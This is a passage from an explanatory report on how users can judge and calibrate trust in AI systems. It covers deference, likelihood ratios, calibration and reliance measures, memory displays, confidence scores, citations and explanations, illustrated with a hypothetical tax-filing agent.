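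Finally, the reasons for calling a process reliable also need support. A simulation that uses random numbers can go wrong if the program that generates them is faulty, so someone has to test that program too. Durán and Formanek say they cannot answer where this chain of checks ends. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, adds that judging a device's reliability requires considering its internal features. If he is right, someone needs to see inside the system, though it may not have to be the user.

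### When to defer to a system

Users of a reliable system still have to decide what to do when they disagree with it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two answers. According to preemptionism, the output of a system that is more reliable than the user should replace her own reasons, because mixing in her less reliable opinion will tend to make the result worse. Lange defends the total evidence view, on which the output is a weighty reason that the user should combine with her others.

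Lange thinks preemptionism is riskier with AI than with human experts. A system's good record may lead users to assume that it has already considered whatever they know, and its failures are hard to spot because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis also ends up without any reasons for it. On his account, a user should normally defer to a system with an established advantage, but should withhold or reconsider deference if any of these conditions holds:

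1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

If Joan remembers uploading both a photograph and a scan of one receipt, the last condition holds, and she should check the total even if the agent knows far more about tax than she does. If she only feels that the total is high, the argument from track records is stronger. Acting on doubts is better than deferring only if the user tends to doubt answers that are more likely to be wrong.

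Lange concedes that few current systems will easily qualify for default deference, partly because a system would have to help users notice when these conditions arise.

### The likelihood-ratio test

Reliabilism can also apply to how a user judges a system. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) describes Ferrario's account, in which a user's confidence that a system is trustworthy is justified if she formed it through a reliable process of assessment. Such a process tends to make perceived trustworthiness match actual trustworthiness. It can do so only if it relies on signs that are more common when the system is right than when it is wrong.

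The likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the system is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the system is wrong:

> likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if right) ÷ P(evidence, if wrong)

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, then gives the new odds. The odds are the probability that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong.

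> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A disclosure therefore justifies more trust only if its likelihood ratio exceeds 1. A ratio of 1 should leave trust unchanged, and a ratio below 1 should reduce it.

Suppose a user thinks an answer has a 50% chance of being right, so the odds are 1. A green tick appears beside 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. Its likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, and seeing it should raise her belief to 1.125 ÷ 2.125, or about 53%. A blue tick appears beside 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Its likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, and seeing it should raise her belief to 8 ÷ 9, or about 89%.

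| Sign | Shown with right answers | Shown with wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Belief if shown | Belief if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green tick | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Blue tick | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.89 | 0.18 |

A missing tick is also evidence, and it is a reason to trust an answer less. If half the answers are right, the green tick appears beside 85% of all answers and is missing from 15%. The user's average belief after looking for it is 0.85 × 0.53 + 0.15 × 0.33, or about 0.5, which is where she started. Likewise, if the blue tick or any other sign of this kind justifies more trust in some answers, it must justify less in others. A display that makes people trust every answer more doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The increase could be justified only if the display was evidence about the system as a whole, such as a good test result.

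Joan's evidence does poorly on this test. The agent links to the same official rule whether or not it applies the rule correctly, so the link's ratio is close to 1. If both earlier returns contained an error that only an examiner would find, there was still about a 99.3% chance that the tax authority would stay silent. The silence therefore has a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.993, or about 1.007, which would raise a belief of 50% to 50.2%.

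Even when the ratio is high, a user's trust is justified in the evidential sense only if she has some reason to think it is high. To measure the ratio, someone has to collect many answers, establish which were right, and count how often the sign appeared with right answers and with wrong ones. A user normally sees the sign without these counts.

She also can't multiply the ratios of several signs unless the signs are independent. If the agent's list of steps and its closing summary contain the same wrong total, Joan learns nothing new by reading the summary as well as the list.

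### Calibration and discrimination

Trust is calibrated when its level matches how often the system is right. The idea goes back several decades. Mehrotra and colleagues trace the term to early research on automation, which defined trust calibration as the relation between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is. If a user states her trust in each answer as a probability, the simplest measure is:

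> calibration gap = average trust − share of answers that are right

A positive gap means too much trust, and a negative gap means too little. Calibration error is a stricter measure, calculated from the gap at each level of trust. For example, if a user gives some answers 90% trust, about 90% of them should be right. Researchers group the answers by level of trust and average the sizes of the groups' gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

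Discrimination is the ability to trust right answers more than wrong ones:

> discrimination = average trust in right answers − average trust in wrong answers

Another common measure is the chance that a user gives more trust to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A user who can't tell them apart scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

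Two imaginary users, Anna and Ben, get the same 100 answers from a system, 80 of which are right. Anna gives every answer an 80% chance of being right and follows them all, so she ends with 80 right. Ben doubts 20 answers, of which 15 are wrong. He gives each of those 20 a 25% chance of being right and each of the other 80 about a 94% chance. He follows the 80, of which 75 are right, and redoes the other 20 himself, getting 12 right (60%). He ends with 87 right.

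| Measure | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 80% | 80% |
| Calibration gap | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.47 |
| Chance of trusting a right answer more than a wrong one | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Right answers at the end | 80 | 87 |

Both users are calibrated on average and have a calibration error of about zero, but only Ben discriminates between right and wrong answers. His extra work improved his results because the answers he doubted were more likely to be wrong. If he had picked 20 answers at random, about 4 would have been wrong. He would then have ended with 64 + 12 = 76 right, fewer than Anna, who did no work. Redoing an answer helps only if the user is more likely to get it right than the system was.

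Users who can discriminate between a system's right and wrong answers can find even a poor system useful. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is no better than chance at a yes-or-no question but whose errors follow a pattern. For example, a credit-scoring model might be accurate for some groups of applicants and inaccurate for others. A loan officer who knew the pattern could trust the model for the groups it judges well. They conclude that trusting a model to be correct means knowing what separates its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than believing that it performs well overall.

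Calibration doesn't prove that trust is justified. Anna may have taken her 80% from a careful published test, or she may say 80% about everything. Her calibration gap would be zero in either case.

### Two rates of appropriate reliance

Reliance measures record what people do with a system's output. The simplest are the overreliance rate (the share of wrong outputs a user follows) and the underreliance rate (the share of right outputs a user rejects). Anna's overreliance rate is 100% and her underreliance rate is 0%. Ben followed 5 of the 20 wrong answers and redid 5 of the 80 right ones, so his rates are 25% and about 6%.

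These rates don't show whether the system changed anyone's mind, since a person who follows correct advice may have already reached the same answer. Schemmer and colleagues addressed this in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) with a method in which people answer a question alone, see the system's advice, and then give a final answer. Researchers count only the cases in which either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both.

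> relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ (switches to right advice + cases of keeping a wrong first answer)

> relative self-reliance = cases of keeping a right first answer ÷ (cases of keeping a right first answer + switches to wrong advice)

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) lists both formulas, along with a combined score that is 1 if both rates are perfect and 0 otherwise. That score is very strict, because one mistake in a thousand cases makes it 0.

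Suppose a user's first answer is wrong in 30 cases where the AI's advice is right, and she switches to the advice in 24 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 24 ÷ 30, or 80%. In another 10 cases her first answer is right and the advice is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 4. Her relative self-reliance is 40%. If she had switched at random, the two rates would add up to about 100% whatever the frequency. Switching in 80% of cases, for example, would give rates of about 80% and 20%. Her total of 120% is therefore a sign that she can tell good advice from bad, at least a little.

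Overall appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice, so it helps to measure responses to right and wrong advice separately. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased overall appropriate reliance and raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

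Researchers couldn't calculate these two rates for Joan, because she never prepares the return herself first. They couldn't calculate them for much everyday use of AI either, where people use a system to avoid doing the task themselves.

### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Many studies measure trust by asking people how far they agree with statements about a system, but the answers predict behaviour only moderately well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's questionnaire scores and their tendency to follow the system's advice, which means the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the advice. A 1994 study described by Mehrotra and colleagues found that information about a system helped people calibrate their confidence in it but had little effect on their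 willingness to take its advice.

Whether people should follow an AI system's answer depends on their own ability as well as on their trust in the system. Suppose a novice and an expert both think that an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The novice, who would be right 60% of the time alone, should follow it, but the expert, who would be right 90% of the time, should not. They would give the same answer on a questionnaire about the system, even though they should act differently.

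People with different levels of trust can act alike, because the decision to follow an answer is usually yes or no. Someone who thinks an answer is 65% likely to be correct and someone who thinks it is 95% likely may both follow it. Questionnaires often measure trust in the system in general, but a person can trust a system overall and still doubt a particular answer.

Distrust can lead people to check advice and then follow it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less trust. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If the evidence supports the advice, a distrustful person who checks it will follow it, just as a trusting person would without checking.

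Some researchers also ask people about trust when nothing is at risk. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because they lose nothing if the model is wrong. They examined seven commonly used collections of language tasks and judged that only two or three demanded enough effort, and carried enough risk, for a meaningful study of trust.

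Observing behaviour avoids some of these problems, but it doesn't show why people relied on an answer. Karnatak and colleagues point out that one user may accept a correct answer after examining the evidence, while another accepts it because the display encouraged her to. Both would count as relying appropriately. To tell them apart, a researcher could replace the correct answer with a wrong one, keep the display the same, and see who still accepted the answer.

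## Showing what a system has stored: training data, documents and memories of the user

Joan's tax agent, like many assistants, has a settings page that lists what it has stored about her. She opens it before signing and finds her age, her piano lessons and her single status, all correct. The list is reassuring, but it has no bearing on the benefits worksheet or the receipt that the agent counted twice. It shows only the information the agent has to work with, and from just one of the three places where AI systems keep information.

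### The three stores

The largest store is what a model learned in training. A language model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it, and the patterns it learns are spread across billions of numbers. Nobody can print these out as a list of facts about tax, so developers describe the training data instead. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023), a survey of transparency research, gives the usual reason, that a system's behaviour follows from the nature of its training data. Joan might learn from such a description that the data stopped before last year's change in the law, but not whether the model had picked up a particular rule.

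The system can also look up stored documents. When a user asks a question, software searches the collection for passages that seem relevant and adds a few to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Joan's receipts and the official tax instructions are such documents. She can read every one, but a list of files doesn't show her which passages the search will find.

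Memories are notes about the user that a system carries from one conversation to the next. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, users could read the notes as a list of separate items. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company began replacing the list in June 2026 with a background process that combines many chats into one picture of the user and displays a summary of it.

| Store | What a developer can show | What the user can read from it | What she can't |
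|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A description of the data | Its sources, size, dates and coverage | What the model learned from it |
| Documents | The files | The exact text available | Which passages the system will find, and what it will make of them |
| Memories | A list of notes or a summary | What the system has recorded about her | Which notes affect a given answer |

Products mix these stores. For example, ChatGPT's memory can draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail as well as past chats, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

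### From good contents to good answers

Someone who trusts a system because of what it has stored is relying on an argument like this:

1. The user can see everything in the store that matters for her task.
2. She can judge whether it is accurate, up to date and sufficient.
3. A system with good contents tends to give good answers.

If all three premises hold, good contents are a reason to trust the system's answers. The argument can still hold if the display has small gaps, since a fair sample of the contents would support it almost as well as the full contents. But the developer decides what to display, and the user can't check that the sample is fair.

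### What the displays leave out

According to OpenAI's help page, the memory summary doesn't include everything ChatGPT remembers. It may omit details that are less relevant or that come from sources the product doesn't display individually. The older list was also incomplete, because from April 2025 ChatGPT could draw on past chats that had left no entry in it. A user who read every item still hadn't seen everything that might affect an answer.

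ChatGPT's memory controls are also easy to misread. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT mention a topic less often but doesn't delete the source, and deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a separate memory that came from it.

Omissions do the most harm when the hidden information is wrong or out of date. Suppose Joan once told her agent that she was supporting her mother, who has since died. If the summary leaves out what she said but the agent can still find the old chat, it may claim her mother as a dependant without Joan having had a chance to correct the information.

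### What ChatGPT saved about its users

Two studies have examined the older kind of memory list using real accounts. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (ACM Web Conference, 2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, and donated it. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries. The researchers searched the message before each entry for phrases such as "remember" or "note that", and found a request for only 84 (4%). ChatGPT had created the rest without a detected request.

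A search for set phrases misses requests that are worded differently, but it would have to miss a great many to change this result. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, also allowed for misspellings and mixed languages in the histories of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and still classed over 95% of memory entries as automatic.

Dash and colleagues found personal data in 28% of the entries, using the GDPR's broad definition, which includes names. Only 7% of entries contained data from the special categories that the law protects more strictly, such as health, but 54% of participants had at least one such entry. These percentages are rough, because the AI model that sorted the entries agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample.

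Whether the entries were true matters more for trust in the answers. Another automated check, which agreed closely with human annotators, rated 77% of entries as statements or paraphrases of what the user had written and 14% as logical inferences. The other 9% had little or no support, though some may have come from uploaded files that the checking model couldn't see. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. The paper's headline figure, that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users said, is based on overlap in wording, and an entry can reuse someone's words to state something false. Zaman and Hoque found a more serious distortion, in which ChatGPT turned passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses.

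Users are well placed to catch mistakes in a system's memories of them, provided they open the list. Nobody knows better than the user whether she likes Nirvana or has diabetes, so the premise that users can judge what a system has stored is strongest for memories.

### Whether laypeople can judge training data

Training data is much harder for a layperson to judge. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 laypeople about 12 ways of explaining an AI system, each presented on a card. Participants selected and sorted the cards for tasks in health, safety, finance and education. One card described the dataset, and participants could see a larger dataset as a reason for confidence. But size alone is a poor guide, because a million tax returns from people in their thirties would teach a system very little about taxing retirement benefits.

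A fuller description might help people look past size. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) adapted datasheets, which machine-learning practitioners use to document their data, for everyday users. Anik's own account of the project, *Does Transparency About Training Data Change How Users Trust AI?*, describes the result as a set of questions in five categories. He and Bunt showed an early version to 17 people in interviews, then studied reactions across four imagined systems. They concluded that the explanations could affect how trustworthy people judged a system to be and help them assess its fairness.

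People may respond to information about training data without judging the system more accurately. Anik and Bunt later warned in *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations* (2023) that such explanations can have bad effects as well as good ones.

Disclosing a flaw doesn't necessarily make people trust a system less. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes an experiment in which some participants learned that a model was biased and which correlations in the data produced the bias. When the model discriminated indirectly, through a person's university, full disclosure made it seem more predictable, which is reasonable because a known bias is easier to anticipate than a hidden one. When the model used a protected characteristic directly, the disclosures had no general effect on ratings of trust.

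*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) provides more worrying evidence. The experiment tested whether padding in an explanation could persuade people that a biased model was fair and useful. Participants saw one of three amounts of padding. The largest added charts of a candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates from the training data. As the title reports, the padding led to unjustified support for the model. The charts and profiles appeared together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but it is a clear case of information about training data increasing trust without justifying it.

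### Holding a fact and using it

A system may fail to use what it has stored, even if the user has seen all of it and judged it correctly. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that learns of a user's peanut allergy while polishing an email, then recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts in a later conversation.

To find out how often this happens, they tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of invented users. Each system first received a series of conversations that revealed the preferences. In the "Know" test, they then asked the system about a preference directly, for example whether the user had any seasonal allergies. In a separate "Act" test, they gave it a task where the preference should matter but wasn't mentioned, such as planning a spring picnic for someone allergic to pollen. A system passed the Act test if another AI model judged that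 its answer took better account of the preference than an answer from the system's own model without any memory.

GPT-4o could recall 99.0% of the preferences users had stated outright but acted on only 37.9% of those it recalled. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the strongest system overall, acted on about two-thirds of what it recalled. Systems did worst on preferences about health and therapy, where ignoring one could do the most harm.

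The Know test measures roughly what a memory list shows a user, which is that the system has the fact. GPT-4o's results therefore give an idea of how well such a list predicts what the system will do. GPT-4o passed 37.7% of all the Act tests on preferences that users had stated outright, and 37.9% of those where it also remembered the preference. A user who learned that GPT-4o had remembered her allergy should have been only 0.2 percentage points more confident that it would act on that memory. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, and a ratio of 1 would mean that remembering was no evidence of acting.

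A memory list is more useful for things the user mentioned only in passing, because the system may have missed them. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 56.1% of such details. Its answers suited 47.1% of the details it recalled and, based on the published figures, about 25% of those it didn't, presumably sometimes by chance. A user who finds no entry for her allergy therefore has good reason to mention it again, but an entry doesn't guarantee that the system will use it.

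Looking up stored text didn't solve the problem. One system that searched past conversations for relevant passages recalled 97.6% of the preferences that users had stated outright, but acted on 45.0% of those. This is only indirect evidence about documents, because the passages came from old chats rather than tax instructions, but models had similar trouble in the tax tests.

How a system organises its notes can greatly affect how often it uses them. With Mem0, a memory tool that extracts short facts from conversations, GPT-4o-mini acted on 54.6% of remembered preferences, up from 16.3%. Two assistants could therefore show Joan the same list of facts but differ this much in how often they used them.

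Users don't always prefer answers that make more use of what a system remembers about them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), users compared answers that drew on their stored memories with answers that didn't. When the instructions called for cautious personalisation, users preferred the personalised answer in 43.3% of comparisons. When the instructions pushed for as much personalisation as possible, they preferred the personalised answer in only 34.6% and the answer without memories in 49.3%. These figures measure preference, so the preferred answers may not have been the correct ones.

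### What users want from memory controls

Many users don't know what a memory list contains. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. Some believed it lasted only for a single conversation. Others thought their chats went into the model's training data, or that the system actively summarised what they said. Several admitted they had no idea, and one AI researcher had never used the feature. Someone who thinks memory ends with the conversation has no reason to look for a list of stored memories, or to hold back anything private.

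The participants wanted much more control than they had. They asked to approve memories before the system saved them, to edit and delete individual items, to set dates for deletion, and to see a warning when new information contradicted old. They also wanted to know what the system had inferred about them and how certain those inferences were. One participant doubted that deleting a memory removed it from the company's database. A memory list can't show whether it does, because the item disappears from the screen either way.

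Some of these wishes concern when a system uses a memory, and a list gives users little control over that. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, one participant had deliberately started a new conversation and didn't want an earlier personal problem to carry over into it. They might have been happy for the companion to remember the problem without mentioning it.

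Finding what shouldn't be in a list of memories also takes a lot of work. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an AI system something and later wanted it forgotten. They sorted these into 15 kinds of information and built a tool that lets users exclude whole kinds from memory in advance. Fifteen people tried both this tool and an ordinary list that they had to clean up afterwards. They said the tool was more usable and trustworthy, and that they understood better what the system would remember. These impressions are encouraging, but they can't establish how reliably the tool keeps private information out.

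Xu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people rated a chatbot lower when it had a memory they couldn't see, and higher when they could see it. Some of that extra trust may be justified when the chatbot has to keep a secret, because the user can at least check whether the secret is in the list of memories. But the results for GPT-4o show that a visible memory is very little evidence that a chatbot's answers are correct.

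### Whether a memory list shows how memories shape answers

A participant in Zhang and colleagues' study complained that ChatGPT announces new memories but "won't tell you which memory was used". OpenAI has since partly addressed this complaint. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported in May that the company was adding "memory sources", which show some of the context behind a personalised answer. OpenAI cautions that these sources may not show every factor.

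Even a complete list of the memories behind an answer wouldn't show how they affected it. Suppose Joan's agent displays the note "gives piano lessons" beside her business expenses. She couldn't tell from the note whether the agent used it only to choose the right form, or also assumed that her expenses were much the same as last year's and didn't look closely at the receipts.

Finding out what a memory does requires comparing answers with and without it. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) argues that tests of AI models need to account for personalisation. Its participants asked ChatGPT 13 set questions from their own accounts and could choose to share their memory logs.

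A ChatGPT user can do a rough version of this by asking the same question in an ordinary chat and in a temporary chat with personalisation off. If the question has one answer for everybody, such as the standard mileage rate for business driving, and the two replies differ, at least one of them is wrong. She would have to ask several times in each chat before concluding that her stored memories caused the difference, because chatbots can give different answers to the same question by chance.

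## Showing confidence, sources and reasons with an answer

Many systems also attach evidence to each answer, such as a confidence score, links to sources or an explanation. This could help users judge an answer much more than a list of memories does, because the evidence can vary from one answer to the next. If Joan's agent put a low score beside the taxable share of her benefits and high scores beside everything else, she would know which figure to check.

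Such evidence helps only if it tends to differ between right and wrong answers, a difference the likelihood ratio measures. Users also have to notice the difference and interpret it correctly. Experiments have found problems at both stages.

### What users can tell from the wording

A language model chooses its words by giving each possible next word a probability. When it answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can look up the probability it gave the letter it chose and treat this as the model's confidence. Users normally see only the text, which may sound equally sure whether that probability was 40% or 95%.

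*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied the gap between a model's confidence in its answers and users' confidence in them. Across two experiments, 301 people read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. To measure the model's confidence on the trivia questions, the researchers asked it whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

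The models' internal confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the participants did. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model was more confident in the right one about 75 to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' usual explanations were more confident in the right one only 59 to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions. The size of that overestimate may not apply to current models, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63% right.

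In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and varied the length of the explanation. People gave lower estimates when the model sounded unsure. They gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on the same measure with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

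The models had written all three versions regardless of their internal confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match that confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Because this was a simulation, participants had no chance to learn over time that the wording was reliable.

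Honest wording did not make people's own answers to the exam questions more accurate. Most participants didn't know enough to improve on the model's answers, and in 82% of cases they chose its answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The participants could only guess, whereas Joan could ask an accountant about a doubtful figure.

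### Confidence scores that mislead

A developer could display the confidence score itself, so users wouldn't have to infer it from the wording. Users would then be exposed to any errors in the score.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on half the puzzles. On eight puzzles the label was a good guide (high confidence when the advice was right, low when it was wrong), and participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven the label was misleading (high when the advice was wrong, low when it was right), and accuracy rose by only 2 points.

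The paper calls the second group of labels miscalibrated, but they were worse than most miscalibrated scores. Scores can all be too high and still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, whereas these labels were misleading every time. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so the puzzles may explain some of the difference.

Together, the high- and low-confidence labels were a good guide on 8 of 15 puzzles, barely better than chance. Participants still rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the label was a good guide made much less difference to these ratings (2.21 against 2.09).

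*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested milder and more realistic errors in stated confidence. In the first experiment, 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI noticed that its confidence was too low, and 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed that it was too high.

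A ten-point error in the AI's confidence was enough to hurt people's results. People with the well-calibrated AI improved their accuracy by 11.9 points after seeing its advice, compared with 7.2 points for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one. People accepted more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident one.

In principle, people who know that an AI's confidence scores run ten points too high can correct for this by subtracting ten. Li and colleagues told another 126 people during practice whether the scores were too high or too low, and showed them which answers were right. About three-quarters of those with a badly calibrated AI now recognised the problem. However, they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before, apparently because they took the error in the scores as a sign that the answers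 were faulty too. People with the overconfident AI accepted less wrong advice but rejected more right advice, so overall they did no better.

A model can also express low confidence by declining to answer. The more often it guesses when it doesn't know, the less a user can infer from the fact that it answered.

Suppose three models each answer half of a user's questions correctly. On the other half, they either respond "I don't know" or guess wrongly. The table shows how the rate of guessing affects the probability that an answer is right when a model gives one.

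| Model | Guesses when it doesn't know | Likelihood ratio of an answer | Chance that an answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 2 | 67% |
| Model B | 25% | 4 | 80% |
| Model C | 5% | 20 | 95% |

Real models also differ in how many answers they have learned. A model that often guesses but has learned nearly all the answers could still be right more often than a cautious model that has learned few. But users of the cautious model can take more reassurance from the fact that it answered.

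### Sources that few people open

Users can open a link to a source and check the answer, or they can take the link's presence as a sign that the answer has support. The second option takes much less effort, but it doesn't work if a chatbot adds links to right and wrong answers alike.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot based on GPT-4 and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, people saw no citations, one citation or five. Some groups got relevant links, and others got links drawn at random from earlier participants' questions.

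Answers without citations received an average rating of 7.73 on a ten-point scale, answers with one citation 8.10, and answers with five 8.17. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, the researchers estimated that relevant citations added about 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13. The effect of random citations is very small, although the paper's abstract reports that citations increased trust even when they were random.

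People could have spotted most random links easily, since hovering over the citation number displayed the web address. Yet they hovered over citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, about 10%. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. Discovering an irrelevant link didn't noticeably reduce their trust in later answers, although it was a good reason to be more careful.

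In this experiment, the researchers searched Google for each answer GPT-4 had already written and attached the top results, so even the relevant links were not the answers' sources. Chatbots that search before they answer may have used the pages they cite, but a user can't tell from the links whether they did.

Links helped more in an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions or similar choices, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each came with an answer from an invented AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's.

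| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first difference is negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers sounded more plausible than its right ones. Sources were the only addition that made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Even so, people who saw only sources got about 53% of the questions right, compared with 50% for random guessing.

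The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and the researchers found them to be real, relevant and generally accurate. Opening one would often have exposed a wrong answer, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants ended up right only 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% of the time if they didn't. More careful people may be more likely to open links, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference.

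### Why an explanation can persuade without informing

In the same experiment, explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Adding an explanation to an answer with sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid most of the benefit of the sources.

The way Kim and colleagues produced the explanations suggests a reason. They asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a fluent paragraph each time, and these paragraphs resembled what it wrote when asked only the question. If a model can justify either answer, its justification is not evidence that the answer it gave is correct.

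Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale. Explanations without sources scored almost the same whether the answer was right (5.52 on average) or wrong (5.51). Explanations also made participants less likely to want to question wrong answers. Without an explanation or sources, they wanted to ask a follow-up question for 65% of the wrong answers, but an explanation reduced this to 28%.

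Some explanations did contain a useful warning, as three of the 12 for wrong answers contradicted themselves and none of the 12 for right answers did. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. A contradiction like this is strong evidence of an error. A consistent explanation is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were also consistent. By these counts, the likelihood ratio in favour of a right answer is 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.3.

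Participants only partly heeded this warning. They agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself, even though they could have checked the Brazil answer, for example, with one division.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) found the same pattern before chatbots became common. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, but people who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Highlighting the words behind the recommendation didn't improve on this (88%). On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations of the AI's first choice made people less accurate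 when the AI was wrong. Explanations written by human experts didn't significantly improve overall accuracy either.

### Whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer

An explanation can give reasons to think an answer is right, or it can describe how the system arrived at it. Kim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's explanation usually gives reasons but does not necessarily describe the process. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer.

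For simple systems, researchers can directly test whether an explanation reflects how the system makes its decisions. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, studied programs that classify tweets as offensive or harmless. They highlighted the four words in each tweet that seemed to matter most to the program, then deleted all the others and ran it again. The most accurate program gave the same classification 98% of the time with the highlighted words and 74% of the time with four random words, so the highlighted words did account for its decisions.

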